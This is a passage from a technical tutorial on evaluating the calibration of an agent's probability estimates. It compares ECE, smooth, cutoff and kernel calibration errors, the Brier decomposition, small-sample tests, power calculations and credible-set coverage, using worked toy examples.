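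Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use an example of this form to argue that the problem with ECE is more than a technicality. Binning does not fix it, because the result can depend heavily on the number of bins. Ten and fifteen equal-width bins are both standard settings. With ten, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups, and the binned ECE is 0.499. With fifteen, one bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and holds both groups, so the binned ECE is 0.

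Whether the jump is a fault depends on how someone will use the probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues regard the agent as almost calibrated, since a negligible correction would make it perfectly calibrated. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, use the same kind of example to show when the jump matters. Suppose an event happens 75% of the time, and a forecaster says 0.749 when it is going to happen and 0.751 when it is not. Anyone who acts only when the probability is at least 0.75 will be wrong every time. The large ECE is then a correct warning, which a measure insensitive to such a small difference would not give. But someone who rounds to the nearest whole percentage before acting would see 75% every time and never notice the reversal. Rounding would remove both the warning and the information in the third decimal place.

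Such cases may be uncommon, because the jump requires the observed frequency to change sharply between neighbouring stated probabilities. If the frequency changes gradually, exact ECE is small whenever a smoothed version of it is small, as *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) explains. In *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues compared binned ECE with a smoothed alternative on trained image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. They called the experiments initial, and image classifiers are very different from agents that report beliefs in words.

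An agent that reports probabilities only in tenths cannot have a large ECE just because its reports are off by a thousandth. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if different stated probabilities are at least 0.1 apart, the average correction needed to make the agent calibrated is at least one eleventh of its exact ECE.

### Smooth error, distance and cutoff error

Theorists have proposed several replacements for ECE. Most are easiest to understand as a contest with a critic who tries to expose the agent. The critic attaches a weight w(p), between −1 and 1, to each stated probability p, and then computes

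E[w(p) · (y − p)]

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For a calibrated agent the result is zero whatever weights the critic picks. If the critic may choose any weights at all, the best choice is +1 wherever the event happens more often than stated and −1 wherever it happens less often, and the result is exact ECE.

*Smooth calibration error* restricts the critic to weights that change gradually, so that w(p) and w(p′) never differ by more than p and p′ do. For the agent that reports 0.499 and 0.501, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002. The weighted errors therefore nearly cancel, leaving a smooth calibration error of 0.5 × 0.499 × 0.002, or about 0.0005.

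Rossellini and colleagues introduced *cutoff calibration error*, which averages the gap between outcome and predicted probability over all beliefs, with a weight of 1 inside one interval of probabilities and 0 outside it, and takes the largest absolute average over all intervals. They reason that a doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% one but does need to know whether a patient is above the 80% mark that triggers treatment. The error depends on both the share of beliefs in the interval and their average bias, so a cutoff error of 0.03 allows an average bias of up to 0.15 in an interval that holds a fifth of the beliefs.

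*Distance from calibration*, from Błasiok and colleagues, is the smallest average change to the stated probabilities that would make the agent perfectly calibrated, and it involves no critic.

| Measure | Card game | Tiger agent saying 0.499 or 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0.11 | 0.499 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.025 | 0.0005 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.07 | at most 0.001 |
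| Cutoff calibration error | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The rows use different scales, so comparisons are more meaningful across a row than down a column. The 0.07 is the average change when predictions of 0.65 and 0.75 move to 0.70, 0.10 moves to 0.20, and 0.90 moves to 0.75. The resulting predictions are calibrated. Correcting each group separately would take a larger average change of 0.11.

Cutoff error also jumps. An interval that starts at 0.5 includes one group of the tiger agent's beliefs but not the other, so the error is 0.25, compared with 0 for the agent that always says 0.5. This sensitivity is intentional, since people act on thresholds. The advantage of cutoff error over exact ECE is that a researcher can estimate it from a limited sample even when no probability repeats.

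Distance from calibration has the most natural meaning of these measures, but a list of probabilities and outcomes does not always determine it. Gopalan and Hu give an example in which half the beliefs are 0.375 and half are 0.625, and the event happens half the time in both groups. The same list can arise in two situations with different distances. If nothing else distinguishes the cases within a group, the only calibrated alternative is to say 0.5 throughout, at a distance of 0.125. If instead the event is certain in a fifth of the 0.375 cases and impossible in a fifth of the 0.625 cases, moving only those beliefs to 0.5 makes everything calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.025.

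Smooth error avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on the record. It is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with that record, which makes it a practical stand-in. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) interpret it more directly as roughly how far one would have to shift the probabilities and outcomes together to reach a perfectly calibrated record. They also show its weakness, which is that a forecaster's smooth error can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a user could go from the worst possible score to a perfect one by reinterpreting the probabilities.

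Researchers who prefer to keep using bins can partly correct binned ECE. Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount, computing binned ECE, and adding the average bin width. This gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but the bound can be loose. With the original five bins, the card game's value rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a newer proposal, in which the user rounds each probability before acting on it. The paper defines an error that limits the resulting loss in any decision task with bounded payoffs. Measuring this error takes little more data than measuring cutoff error.

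### Splitting the Brier score

All these measures give a perfect result to an agent that always states the average rate. The Brier score does not, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of splitting it that shows why. For a single yes-or-no event,

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Despite its name, it is a penalty, so lower is better. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall rate ȳ, and it is high when the agent's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. *Uncertainty* is ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends only on the cases.

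Five agents have each heard one sound in the Tiger problem, and each states a probability that the tiger is on the left. The tiger is on the left half the time, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.25 for every agent. The scores here count only the event that the tiger is on the left, so they are half the two-state Brier scores given earlier for the same problem.

| Agent | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
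|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Says 0.95 after a sound from the left, 0.05 after one from the right | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1225 | 0.1375 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 0.85 or 0.15 (the exact posterior) | 0 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.1275 |
| Says 0.15 after a sound from the left, 0.85 after one from the right | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.1225 | 0.6175 |

The agents in the top two rows have the same ECE and the same reliability, but the one that ignores the sound has nearly twice the Brier score of the one that uses it. The overconfident listener also has a much lower Brier score than the agent that always reports 0.5, which has learned nothing. Ranking these two by ECE alone would reverse their order, because only the constant agent is calibrated.

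The agent in the bottom row has confused left with right, yet its resolution is as good as the exact filter's, because resolution ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always certain and always wrong, which has the highest possible resolution. High resolution means that the stated probabilities contain information about the outcome. Someone who knew about the reversal could recover that information, but only the reliability term shows that the probabilities are wrong as stated.

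An agent that always states the overall rate has a Brier score equal to the uncertainty. Any other agent does better exactly when its resolution exceeds its reliability penalty. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the question. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always stating the overall rate would have scored about 0.216. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 0.234. Its reliability penalty must have been larger than its resolution, so replacing all its forecasts with the overall rate would have improved its score.

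Li and colleagues also compared the Brier score of Claude Opus forecasts on those later questions with the score on questions that had resolved by the end of 2024, which the training data may have covered.

| | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier | 0.207 | 0.193 |

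The Brier score improved because the later questions had more lopsided outcomes, which lowered the uncertainty term by 0.018 whatever the model did. The model's own contribution, resolution minus reliability, fell from 0.025 to 0.022. Its forecasts were better calibrated on the later questions but separated likely from unlikely events less well, as one would expect if the model had become more cautious. The 95% intervals for the two periods overlap on both components, so neither change is certain. Because the uncertainty term depends on the events and not on the forecasts, Brier scores from agents that played different games are hard to compare without first subtracting it.

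Murphy's terms require groups of forecasts with the same stated probability. In practice, forecasts are grouped into bins, so the terms have the usual problems of binning. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, sorts each agent's 350 forecasts into ten equal-width bins. As a result, the three terms do not add up exactly to the Brier score, but the discrepancy is only about 0.002.

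### More than two hidden states

Most beliefs cover more than two states, and calibration can then mean several things. Lane distinguishes three of them, each stated here in terms of hidden states:

- *Top-state calibration*: when the agent gives its most likely state probability p, that state is the true one in a fraction p of cases.
- *Each-state calibration*: for every state separately, when the agent gives it probability p, it is the true one in a fraction p of cases.
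- *Whole-distribution calibration*: among all cases with the same complete belief, the states occur with exactly the frequencies in that belief.

Top-state calibration is the most common form in published work and the only one that can be tested when an agent reports just its best guess and its confidence in that guess. But it can miss serious errors. For example, a diagnostic agent might give a certain type of patient a 0.6 probability of a common infection, 0.3 of an allergy and 0.1 of a dangerous infection, when 60% of these patients have the common infection, 10% the allergy and 30% the dangerous infection. The agent passes the top-state check, even though the dangerous infection is three times as frequent as it predicts. A doctor deciding whether to order an urgent test needs an accurate probability of the dangerous infection, which this check doesn't test.

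Checking each state separately would catch that error, but it can miss others. Suppose an object lies under one of three cups. The agent can always rule out one cup and divides its belief evenly between the other two. The three resulting beliefs occur equally often.

| Stated belief for cups 1, 2, 3 | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.2, 0, 0.8 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 |

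The agent gives cup 1 a probability of 0.5 in the top two rows. The object is under that cup 80% of the time in one row and 20% in the other, which averages to 50%. The same holds for cups 2 and 3, so the agent passes the check for every cup. But the probabilities in every complete belief it states are wrong, and with correct ones it could find the object 80% of the time instead of 50%.

Only the whole-distribution check detects this, and it needs far more data because complete beliefs seldom repeat. If an agent reports probabilities in tenths, there are 11 possible beliefs over two states, 66 over three and 352,716 over twelve. Collecting twenty cases of each belief would require 220 scored beliefs with two states and over seven million with twelve. An agent will not use every possible belief, but with twelve states most of the beliefs it does use will occur only once or twice. Derr and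 colleagues think useful guarantees for the whole distribution are unrealistic when there are many states.

One compromise is to group beliefs by a feature that matters for the decision. For example, a warning system in Wisconsin schools estimated each pupil's chance of graduating on time and sorted pupils into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. Staff acted on the category, so a calibration test can compare the average prediction in each category with the graduation rate there. This requires only three groups, however many different probabilities the system produces. In this case the averages did not match the graduation rates, although the high-risk pupils did graduate least often. For an agent, the natural way to group beliefs is by the action they lead to.

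*Kernel calibration error* does without groups altogether. It compares scored beliefs in pairs and gives more weight to pairs whose beliefs are similar. Widmann and colleagues proposed it for problems with many states in 2019. For each belief b, let the error e(s) be 1 − b(s) for the true state and −b(s) for every other state. The squared kernel error is then the average, over pairs of independent cases, of

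k(b, b′) · Σₛ e(s) · e′(s)

The sum is positive when the two errors point the same way. The kernel k is a similarity weight that equals 1 for identical beliefs and shrinks as beliefs become less similar. If the agent is calibrated, its errors have no consistent direction and the average is zero.

For the cups, k is e^(−d), where d is the sum of the absolute differences between two beliefs. Any two different beliefs in the table are 1 apart, which gives a weight of 0.37. On average, a pair with the same belief contributes 0.18, and a pair with different beliefs contributes −0.09 × 0.37. A third of pairs have the same belief, so the squared error is 0.038. Because this is above zero, the test detects the miscalibration that the cup-by-cup check missed.

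The user must still choose how quickly the weight shrinks. If k were close to 1 for every pair, the positive and negative contributions for the cups would cancel completely, just as opposite errors do in a wide bin. If k shrank very fast, hardly any pairs would count. For two states, Błasiok and colleagues prove that the Laplace kernel, used here, gives an error that tracks the distance from calibration, while the popular Gaussian kernel does not. The resulting value, 0.038, is also harder to interpret than ECE because it is not an average gap between a probability and a frequency.

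### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what one wants to know about the agent's beliefs.

| Question | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| In which range are the probabilities too high or too low? | Reliability diagram | Opposite errors within a bin |
| How far off are they on average? | ECE, by exact value if the agent uses a few round numbers | Sensitivity to the bins if it does not |
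| Would a small correction make the agent calibrated? | Smooth calibration error | Small errors next to a decision threshold |
| Are the probabilities biased above or below some threshold? | Cutoff calibration error | Large biases in ranges the agent rarely uses |
| Do the beliefs tell different cases apart? | Resolution | Reversed probabilities, which score just as well |
| Can one trust the agent's confidence in its best guess? | Top-state ECE | Errors about every other state |
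| Can one trust the probability of one particular state, such as a dangerous disease? | ECE for that state | Errors that cancel across different complete beliefs |
| Can one trust the whole belief? | Kernel calibration error | The choice of kernel |

Evaluations should report resolution alongside any calibration measure, because an agent can score well on calibration alone by always predicting the base rate. When ECE is large but smooth calibration error is small, the agent's errors at neighbouring probabilities mostly cancel out. The evaluator should next check whether any of the agent's actions depend on such small differences in probability.

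## What a small number of observations can show

Every measure of calibration compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, which vary by chance. Even an agent with perfect beliefs will therefore almost never have a measured error of exactly zero, and with few observations chance can account for most of the error. The calculations in this section assume independent cases, but beliefs from the same episode are usually correlated, so fifty beliefs from one game can carry much less information than fifty from separate games.

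### The measured error of a perfectly calibrated agent

Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent states 50 probabilities, five in each of ten equal-width bins. For simplicity, let each one sit at the middle of its bin: 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the agent states p in m cases, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). For a bell-shaped distribution the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation, so

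average gap ≈ 0.80 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

With m = 5, the gap is 0.08 in the two outermost bins and rises to 0.18 in the two middle ones. The average over all ten bins is 0.14 (an exact binomial calculation gives 0.145). The agent will therefore typically show an ECE of about 0.14, although its true ECE is zero. About one such agent in twenty would show an ECE of 0.20 or more.

With 5,000 beliefs there are 500 in each bin, a hundred times as many, so every gap shrinks by a factor of ten and the typical ECE is 0.014. Two equally good agents can therefore have measured errors of 0.14 and 0.014 just because one played fewer games.

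For beliefs spread evenly in this way, the chance error is roughly 0.32 × √(bins/beliefs). With ten bins, reducing it to 0.02 takes about 2,500 beliefs. Using fewer bins also reduces it, but allows more opposite miscalibrations to cancel out within each bin.

The card game in the previous section had 100 beliefs, 20 at each of five stated probabilities, and an ECE of 0.11. A calibrated agent that stated the same probabilities would have an average ECE of 0.07, so the 0.11 is much weaker evidence of miscalibration than it appears.

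### Debiased estimates

The bias is easiest to remove from the *squared* calibration error, which is the reliability term of the Brier score. In each group, chance adds the variance of the observed frequency to the squared gap, and a researcher can estimate that variance and subtract it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, studied an estimator of this kind from meteorology:

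debiased squared error = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · [(p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)² − ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/(nₖ − 1)]

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for binned ECE. In the card game, the squared error is 0.0155 before correction and 0.0061 after. The square roots, 0.12 and 0.08, are on the same scale as ECE.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed for a rough estimate of the squared error grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only to the square root of that number with it. Going from 10 bins to 100 takes about ten times as much data without the correction and about three times as much with it.

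For a calibrated agent that states a few fixed probabilities, the corrected value averages zero, so it is often negative. Researchers should report negative values as they are, because rounding them up to zero or averaging only the positive ones brings back part of the bias.

Ordinary ECE has no such simple correction, because it averages absolute gaps. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new frequencies scattered around the observed ones, measuring how much the ECE rises on average, and subtracting that rise. In the card game, the simulated ECE averages 0.132, 0.022 above the measured 0.11, so the corrected value is 0.088.

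This correction is too small when the agent is calibrated. The observed frequencies already contain one round of chance variation, and the simulation adds a second. With two equal rounds, the average gap is √2 times as large as with one. The method subtracts only the increase, which is about 41% of the chance error, so the calibrated agent with 50 beliefs would still have an ECE of about 0.08.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias of several estimators of calibration error. They used simulated data with a known calibration error, modelled on the outputs of ten image classifiers. Equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins throughout.

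They also proposed a "sweep" that increases the number of equal-count bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. On the simulated classifiers, its average absolute bias was 31% lower than the debiased estimator's. For perfectly calibrated models, however, the sweep overestimated the error by more than the debiased estimator did. The best choice therefore depends on how well calibrated the agent is, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

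The sweep also assumes that beliefs with higher stated probabilities come true more often. In the card game, the 0.90 beliefs came true less often than the 0.75 ones, so the sweep would stop before it reached five bins.

All the binned estimators can also underestimate calibration error, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Debiasing removes the effect of chance but does not correct for this cancellation. When Kumar and colleagues tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 images, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but found with finer bins that the true error was at least twice that.

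### Simulating a calibrated agent

Researchers can avoid correcting the estimate altogether by asking how often a calibrated agent would do as badly. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Keep the agent's stated probabilities fixed.
2. For each belief, draw a simulated outcome using the stated probability. A belief of 0.9 comes true in 90% of simulations.
3. Compute the calibration error of the simulated record.
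4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated errors at least as large as the real one.

The bias does no harm here, because it affects the simulated errors as much as the real error. The method also works with any of the measures in the previous section, as Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*. To test beliefs over many states, one draws a state from each complete belief and computes, for example, the kernel calibration error.

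The card game is small enough to work out the probabilities exactly. A calibrated agent stating those 100 probabilities would have an ECE of 0.11 or more 8% of the time. The agent therefore passes at the usual 5% level. It would have failed with an ECE of 0.12 or more.

For records like this one, the p-value should count simulated errors that equal the real one as well as those that are larger. *Classifier Calibration* counts only the larger ones, which would make the p-value 4% and fail the agent. Under that rule, 8% of calibrated agents would fail instead of at most 5%. The problem disappears when probabilities hardly ever repeat.

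A variant known as consistency resampling also redraws the stated probabilities, with replacement, before simulating the outcomes. Redrawing them accounts for the different mix of probabilities the agent would have stated in another set of games. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) credits the method to Bröcker and Smith. Lane adds that it can work with smaller datasets than the ordinary bootstrap, which reuses only outcomes that occurred.

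The same simulations can supply a band for a reliability diagram. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses a central range of the simulated frequencies at each stated probability, such as the middle 95%. All five points in the card game fall inside such a band. The 0.90 group had 15 successes in 20, the lowest count in its band of 15 to 20. Because the band applies to one point at a time, a calibrated agent with many groups will often have a point or two outside it.

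### Tests that do not depend on one choice of bins

A resampling test based on binned ECE still misses errors that cancel within the bins. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, deal with this by testing at several bin widths. For each belief, let the error e be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated probability. Within each bin, T-Cal multiplies the errors of every pair of different beliefs and combines the products:

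T = (1/n) · Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ eᵢ · eⱼ

As with kernel calibration error, a product is positive when the two errors point the same way. Leaving out each belief's product with itself removes the bias, so T averages zero for a calibrated agent. The adaptive version of the test uses 2, 4, 8 and more bins, with a stricter threshold at each bin width to keep the total false-alarm rate within the chosen limit.

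T-Cal is guaranteed to wrongly fail a calibrated predictor at most 5% of the time (or whatever limit the user sets), at any sample size. It is also guaranteed to detect a sufficiently large error with high probability, provided that the gap between stated probability and frequency changes smoothly and the predictions are spread fairly evenly. When the smoothness is known, the smallest error T-Cal can reliably detect is within a constant factor of the best any test can achieve, and the adaptive version does only slightly worse. Lee and colleagues also prove that some smoothness assumption is necessary, because no test can reliably detect gaps that fluctuate arbitrarily fast.

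For two states and a gap that changes at a limited rate, the smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving it takes nearly six times as much data. With twelve states, the exponent is −2/15, and halving the error takes about 180 times as much data.

The thresholds behind the first guarantee are very conservative. With 100 two-state beliefs in five bins, an agent fails under the published formula only if its typical gap (the square root of T) reaches about 0.38. Simulating a calibrated agent with evenly spread beliefs gives a threshold of about 0.10. Lee and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by resampling.

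The T-Cal paper applies its test to image classifiers after several kinds of recalibration, adding binomial tests for methods that output only a few distinct probabilities. One classifier failed with an ECE of 0.62%, while another passed with 1.13%, so a smaller ECE does not guarantee better evidence for calibration. Passing does not show that a model is calibrated either, since the test may have had too little data to detect the error.

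A test from 2026 does without bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the beliefs by stated probability and multiply the errors of neighbours only:

R = (1/n) · Σᵢ eᵢ · eᵢ₊₁

Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.90 to four events, and only the first and last occur. The errors (outcome minus probability) are 0.20, −0.82, −0.85 and 0.10. The products of neighbouring errors are −0.164, 0.697 and −0.085, and R is their sum divided by four, or 0.112. Four beliefs are too few to establish a pattern, but a positive R over a long record means that similar beliefs tend to be wrong in the same direction.

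The test comes in two versions:

- The *finite-sample* version limits false alarms to the chosen rate at any sample size from four upwards. It fails the agent if R exceeds 2√(σ² log(2/α)/n) + 2 log(2/α)/(3n), where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and σ² is the average of z(1 − z)z′(1 − z′) over neighbouring probabilities z and z′.
- The *asymptotic* version uses a bell-curve approximation. At the 5% level, it fails the agent if √n · R, divided by the root mean square of z(1 − z), exceeds 1.645. Its false-alarm rate is only guaranteed to approach 5% as n grows.

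With 100 beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the finite-sample threshold for R is 0.095 and the asymptotic one is 0.030, equivalent to typical gaps of 0.31 and 0.17. In simulations with 100 cases, both versions of the test kept false alarms within the limit, but the asymptotic version detected miscalibration much more often. The asymptotic version was also about as powerful as a kernel-based test and ran far faster. It is therefore more useful at around 100 cases, unless someone needs the strict guarantee that the finite-sample version provides.

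At this sample size, both versions need a larger gap than the 0.10 that T-Cal needs with five bins and a simulated threshold. Comparing each belief only with its neighbours loses information when the agent's beliefs are too high or too low over a wide range. The rank test does better when the errors switch sign often across the range of beliefs. In an example from Chatterjee and Barber, the gap switches between +0.2 and −0.2 across 25 cycles, so the true squared error is 0.04. Ten bins can capture at most 0.016 of that 0.04, however much data there is, while R averages at least 0.03 with 2,100 or more cases.

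T-Cal and the basic rank test assume probabilities rarely repeat, so neither suits an agent that reports round numbers. Chatterjee and Barber extend their results to repeated values. When an agent uses only a few values, an ordinary binomial test at each one is simpler.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an agent's 0.9 beliefs come true only 80% of the time. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting this. For a test of a single stated probability p₀ when the true frequency is p₁, the number of cases needed is approximately

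n = [(z₁ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. At the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test, which looks only for overconfidence, and 1.960 for a two-sided test, which looks for errors in either direction. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the one-sided calculation is

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

and the two-sided one gives 86.

| Stated probability | True frequency | Cases, one-sided | Cases, two-sided |
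|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 69 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 253 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 153 | 194 |

Detecting a gap of 0.05 between the stated probability and the true frequency takes nearly four times as many cases as detecting a gap of 0.10. A gap of 0.10 is also harder to detect when the stated probability is 0.5 than when it is 0.9, because outcomes vary more when the probability is near one half.

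These figures count only the beliefs stated at that probability. An agent that assigns 0.9 to one belief in five would need to state about 345 beliefs in total for the one-sided test, or 430 for the two-sided test. Large errors can be detected with much less data. The high-confidence captures in Regent Chess were so rarely correct that a few dozen were enough to show overconfidence.

If an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 20 beliefs, it fails an exact one-sided test when at least five of them turn out false. If the true frequency is 0.8, this happens 37% of the time, so the test will usually miss the error.

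The 0.90 group in the card game had five failures in 20, which has a one-sided p-value of 4.3%. That would count as evidence only if the researcher had decided beforehand to test this group for overconfidence. Picking the worst of five groups after seeing the results makes a false alarm much more likely.

General tests for any kind of miscalibration need even more data. In simulations with evenly spread probabilities, Roelofs and colleagues found that fewer than 500 cases reliably revealed only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000. A researcher with a particular worry, such as overconfidence at 0.9, should therefore test for it directly.

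### Very confident beliefs that have never failed

An agent may say 0.99 on twenty occasions and be right every time. To see how much this proves, let q be the agent's true failure rate. The chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 14%, so the record is consistent with an agent that should have reported a success probability of 0.86. At the same confidence level, it takes 299 successes in a row to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

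Such a belief is easier to refute than to confirm. If the agent's 0.99 were correct, two or more failures in 20 cases would occur less than 2% of the time. If 0.999 were correct, even one failure in 20 would be that unlikely. A short record can therefore show that an agent is far too confident, but it cannot justify stating 0.999 rather than 0.99. This limit matters most when a rare failure does great harm, as with the tiger behind the door.

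### What theory can guarantee

Guaranteeing that an agent's calibration error is small is a different problem from testing whether the agent is perfectly calibrated, and for exact ECE such a guarantee is impossible in general. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a proof that, for any method of estimating squared ECE, there is some environment in which the estimate is badly wrong on average, however large the sample. If the predictions cover a range around 0.5, the average estimate can be off by at least 0.125. The proof requires predictions that vary continuously, so it does not apply to an agent that reports only tenths, because with enough data every value that agent uses will recur many times.

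Cutoff calibration error, which looks for bias across any interval of probabilities, does have a guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n cases is within

(20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value. At 95% confidence the numerator is 22.4. Since cutoff error can never exceed 1, the bound says nothing until n reaches about 504. At 1,000 cases it allows an error of 0.71, and getting it down to 0.05 would take about 200,000.

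The estimate is much more accurate than the bound suggests. For a calibrated agent with evenly spread beliefs, chance alone produces an average cutoff error of about 0.65/√n, or 0.03 at 500 cases. The bound's constant is large because the proof has to cover every possible environment. For small samples, a resampling test based on cutoff error is far more informative than the bound.

Qiao (2026) proved in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that estimating distance from calibration to within ε requires a number of cases that grows at least in proportion to √N/ε, where N is the number of distinct inputs. For an agent, an input is everything it has seen and done so far, so N can be astronomically large even in a simple game.

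The distance can depend on how often each situation ends one way or the other, but most situations in the record occur only once. The square root appears as it does in the birthday problem, because with N possible situations it takes about √N cases before any situation is likely to repeat.

Overestimates are easier to avoid. With on the order of 1/ε³ cases, the distance measured on the sample is unlikely to exceed the true distance by more than ε, whatever N is. A large measured distance is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a small one is not good evidence of calibration. Smooth calibration error is better for small samples because on the order of 1/ε² cases are enough to avoid large errors in either direction, however many distinct inputs there are.

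### Reporting 20, 100 or 1,000 independent cases

The table shows the results of the calculations above for three sample sizes. The ECE and bias columns are for beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The next column is for the case where every belief is 0.9, and gives the true frequency at which a one-sided test has 80% power.

| Cases | Typical ECE of a calibrated agent, ten bins | 95% margin for average bias | True frequency detectable at a stated 0.9 | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
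|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | ±0.18 | 0.70 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.10 | ±0.08 | 0.82 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | ±0.025 | 0.875 | 0.3% |

Twenty cases can reveal only severe overconfidence. The useful figures to report are the raw counts, the average belief beside the overall frequency, and an interval for any one group of beliefs chosen in advance. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not worth reporting with so few cases.

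A hundred cases are enough to test one stated probability or to compare two or three broad groups, such as low, middle and high stated probabilities. A researcher who reports an expected calibration error (ECE) should also report the average ECE of simulated calibrated agents and the p-value. Even if the p-value is above 5%, the agent's stated probabilities could still be off by several percentage points.

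With 1,000 cases, a reliability diagram with a consistency band, a debiased squared error and the asymptotic rank test all become informative. But each of ten equal-count bins holds only 100 beliefs, so the observed frequency in a bin near 0.8 is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Chance can still produce differences of one or two points in ECE between agents.

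## Coverage of credible sets and intervals

When an agent must locate one piece among a dozen or estimate a price, its belief covers too many possibilities to check one at a time. An evaluator can instead turn each belief into a credible set and count how often the set contains the truth.

### From a belief to a set

If the states are separate possibilities, the credible set consists of the most probable states, added in descending order until their total probability reaches the chosen level. Suppose a Regent Chess agent gives five pieces probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.03. Its 90% set contains the first three pieces, which total 0.92, and no smaller set reaches 90%.

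For a number, the usual method is to take quantiles, so a 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the belief to the 95th. This interval can differ from the most-probable-first set. For example, if a robot cannot tell which of two distant rooms it is in, its belief has two peaks. The quantile interval includes all the space between the peaks, while the most-probable-first set consists of two short pieces.

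Many studies of language models skip this step and ask the model for an interval's endpoints. The endpoints are enough for a coverage test, but they don't show how the model distributes its belief within the interval.

### Why correct beliefs cover too often

When there are few states, a credible set's coverage can rarely equal the chosen level exactly. In the Tiger problem, an agent that has heard one sound assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being behind one door. Its 90% set must therefore contain both doors, so it always covers the truth. After two matching sounds, the probability rises to 0.97, and the set contains one door and covers the truth 97% of the time. After two conflicting sounds, the probability returns to 0.5 and the set again contains both doors. Averaged over all pairs of sounds, the 90% sets of an agent with exact beliefs cover the truth about 98% of the time.

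This excess can hide serious overconfidence. The earlier agent expects the sounds to be right 85% of the time, but they are right only 65% of the time, so its beliefs of 0.97 come true only 78% of the time. The sounds conflict in 45% of games, and in those games its 90% set contains both doors and therefore always includes the correct one. Across all games, its 90% sets cover the truth 88% of the time, so an evaluator who saw 88 hits in 100 games would find nothing wrong.

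The simplest remedy is to compare the hits with the total probability of each set rather than with the chosen level. This agent's sets have an average probability of 0.98, so 100 games should produce about two misses. They produce about twelve, and the chance of that would be less than one in a million if the beliefs were correct.

In *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020) found the same difference in genetics, where researchers use credible sets to shortlist DNA variants that may cause a disease. In simulations that matched the assumed prior, the chosen level was lower than the true coverage on average, while the summed probability of the variants in the set was an unbiased estimate of it.

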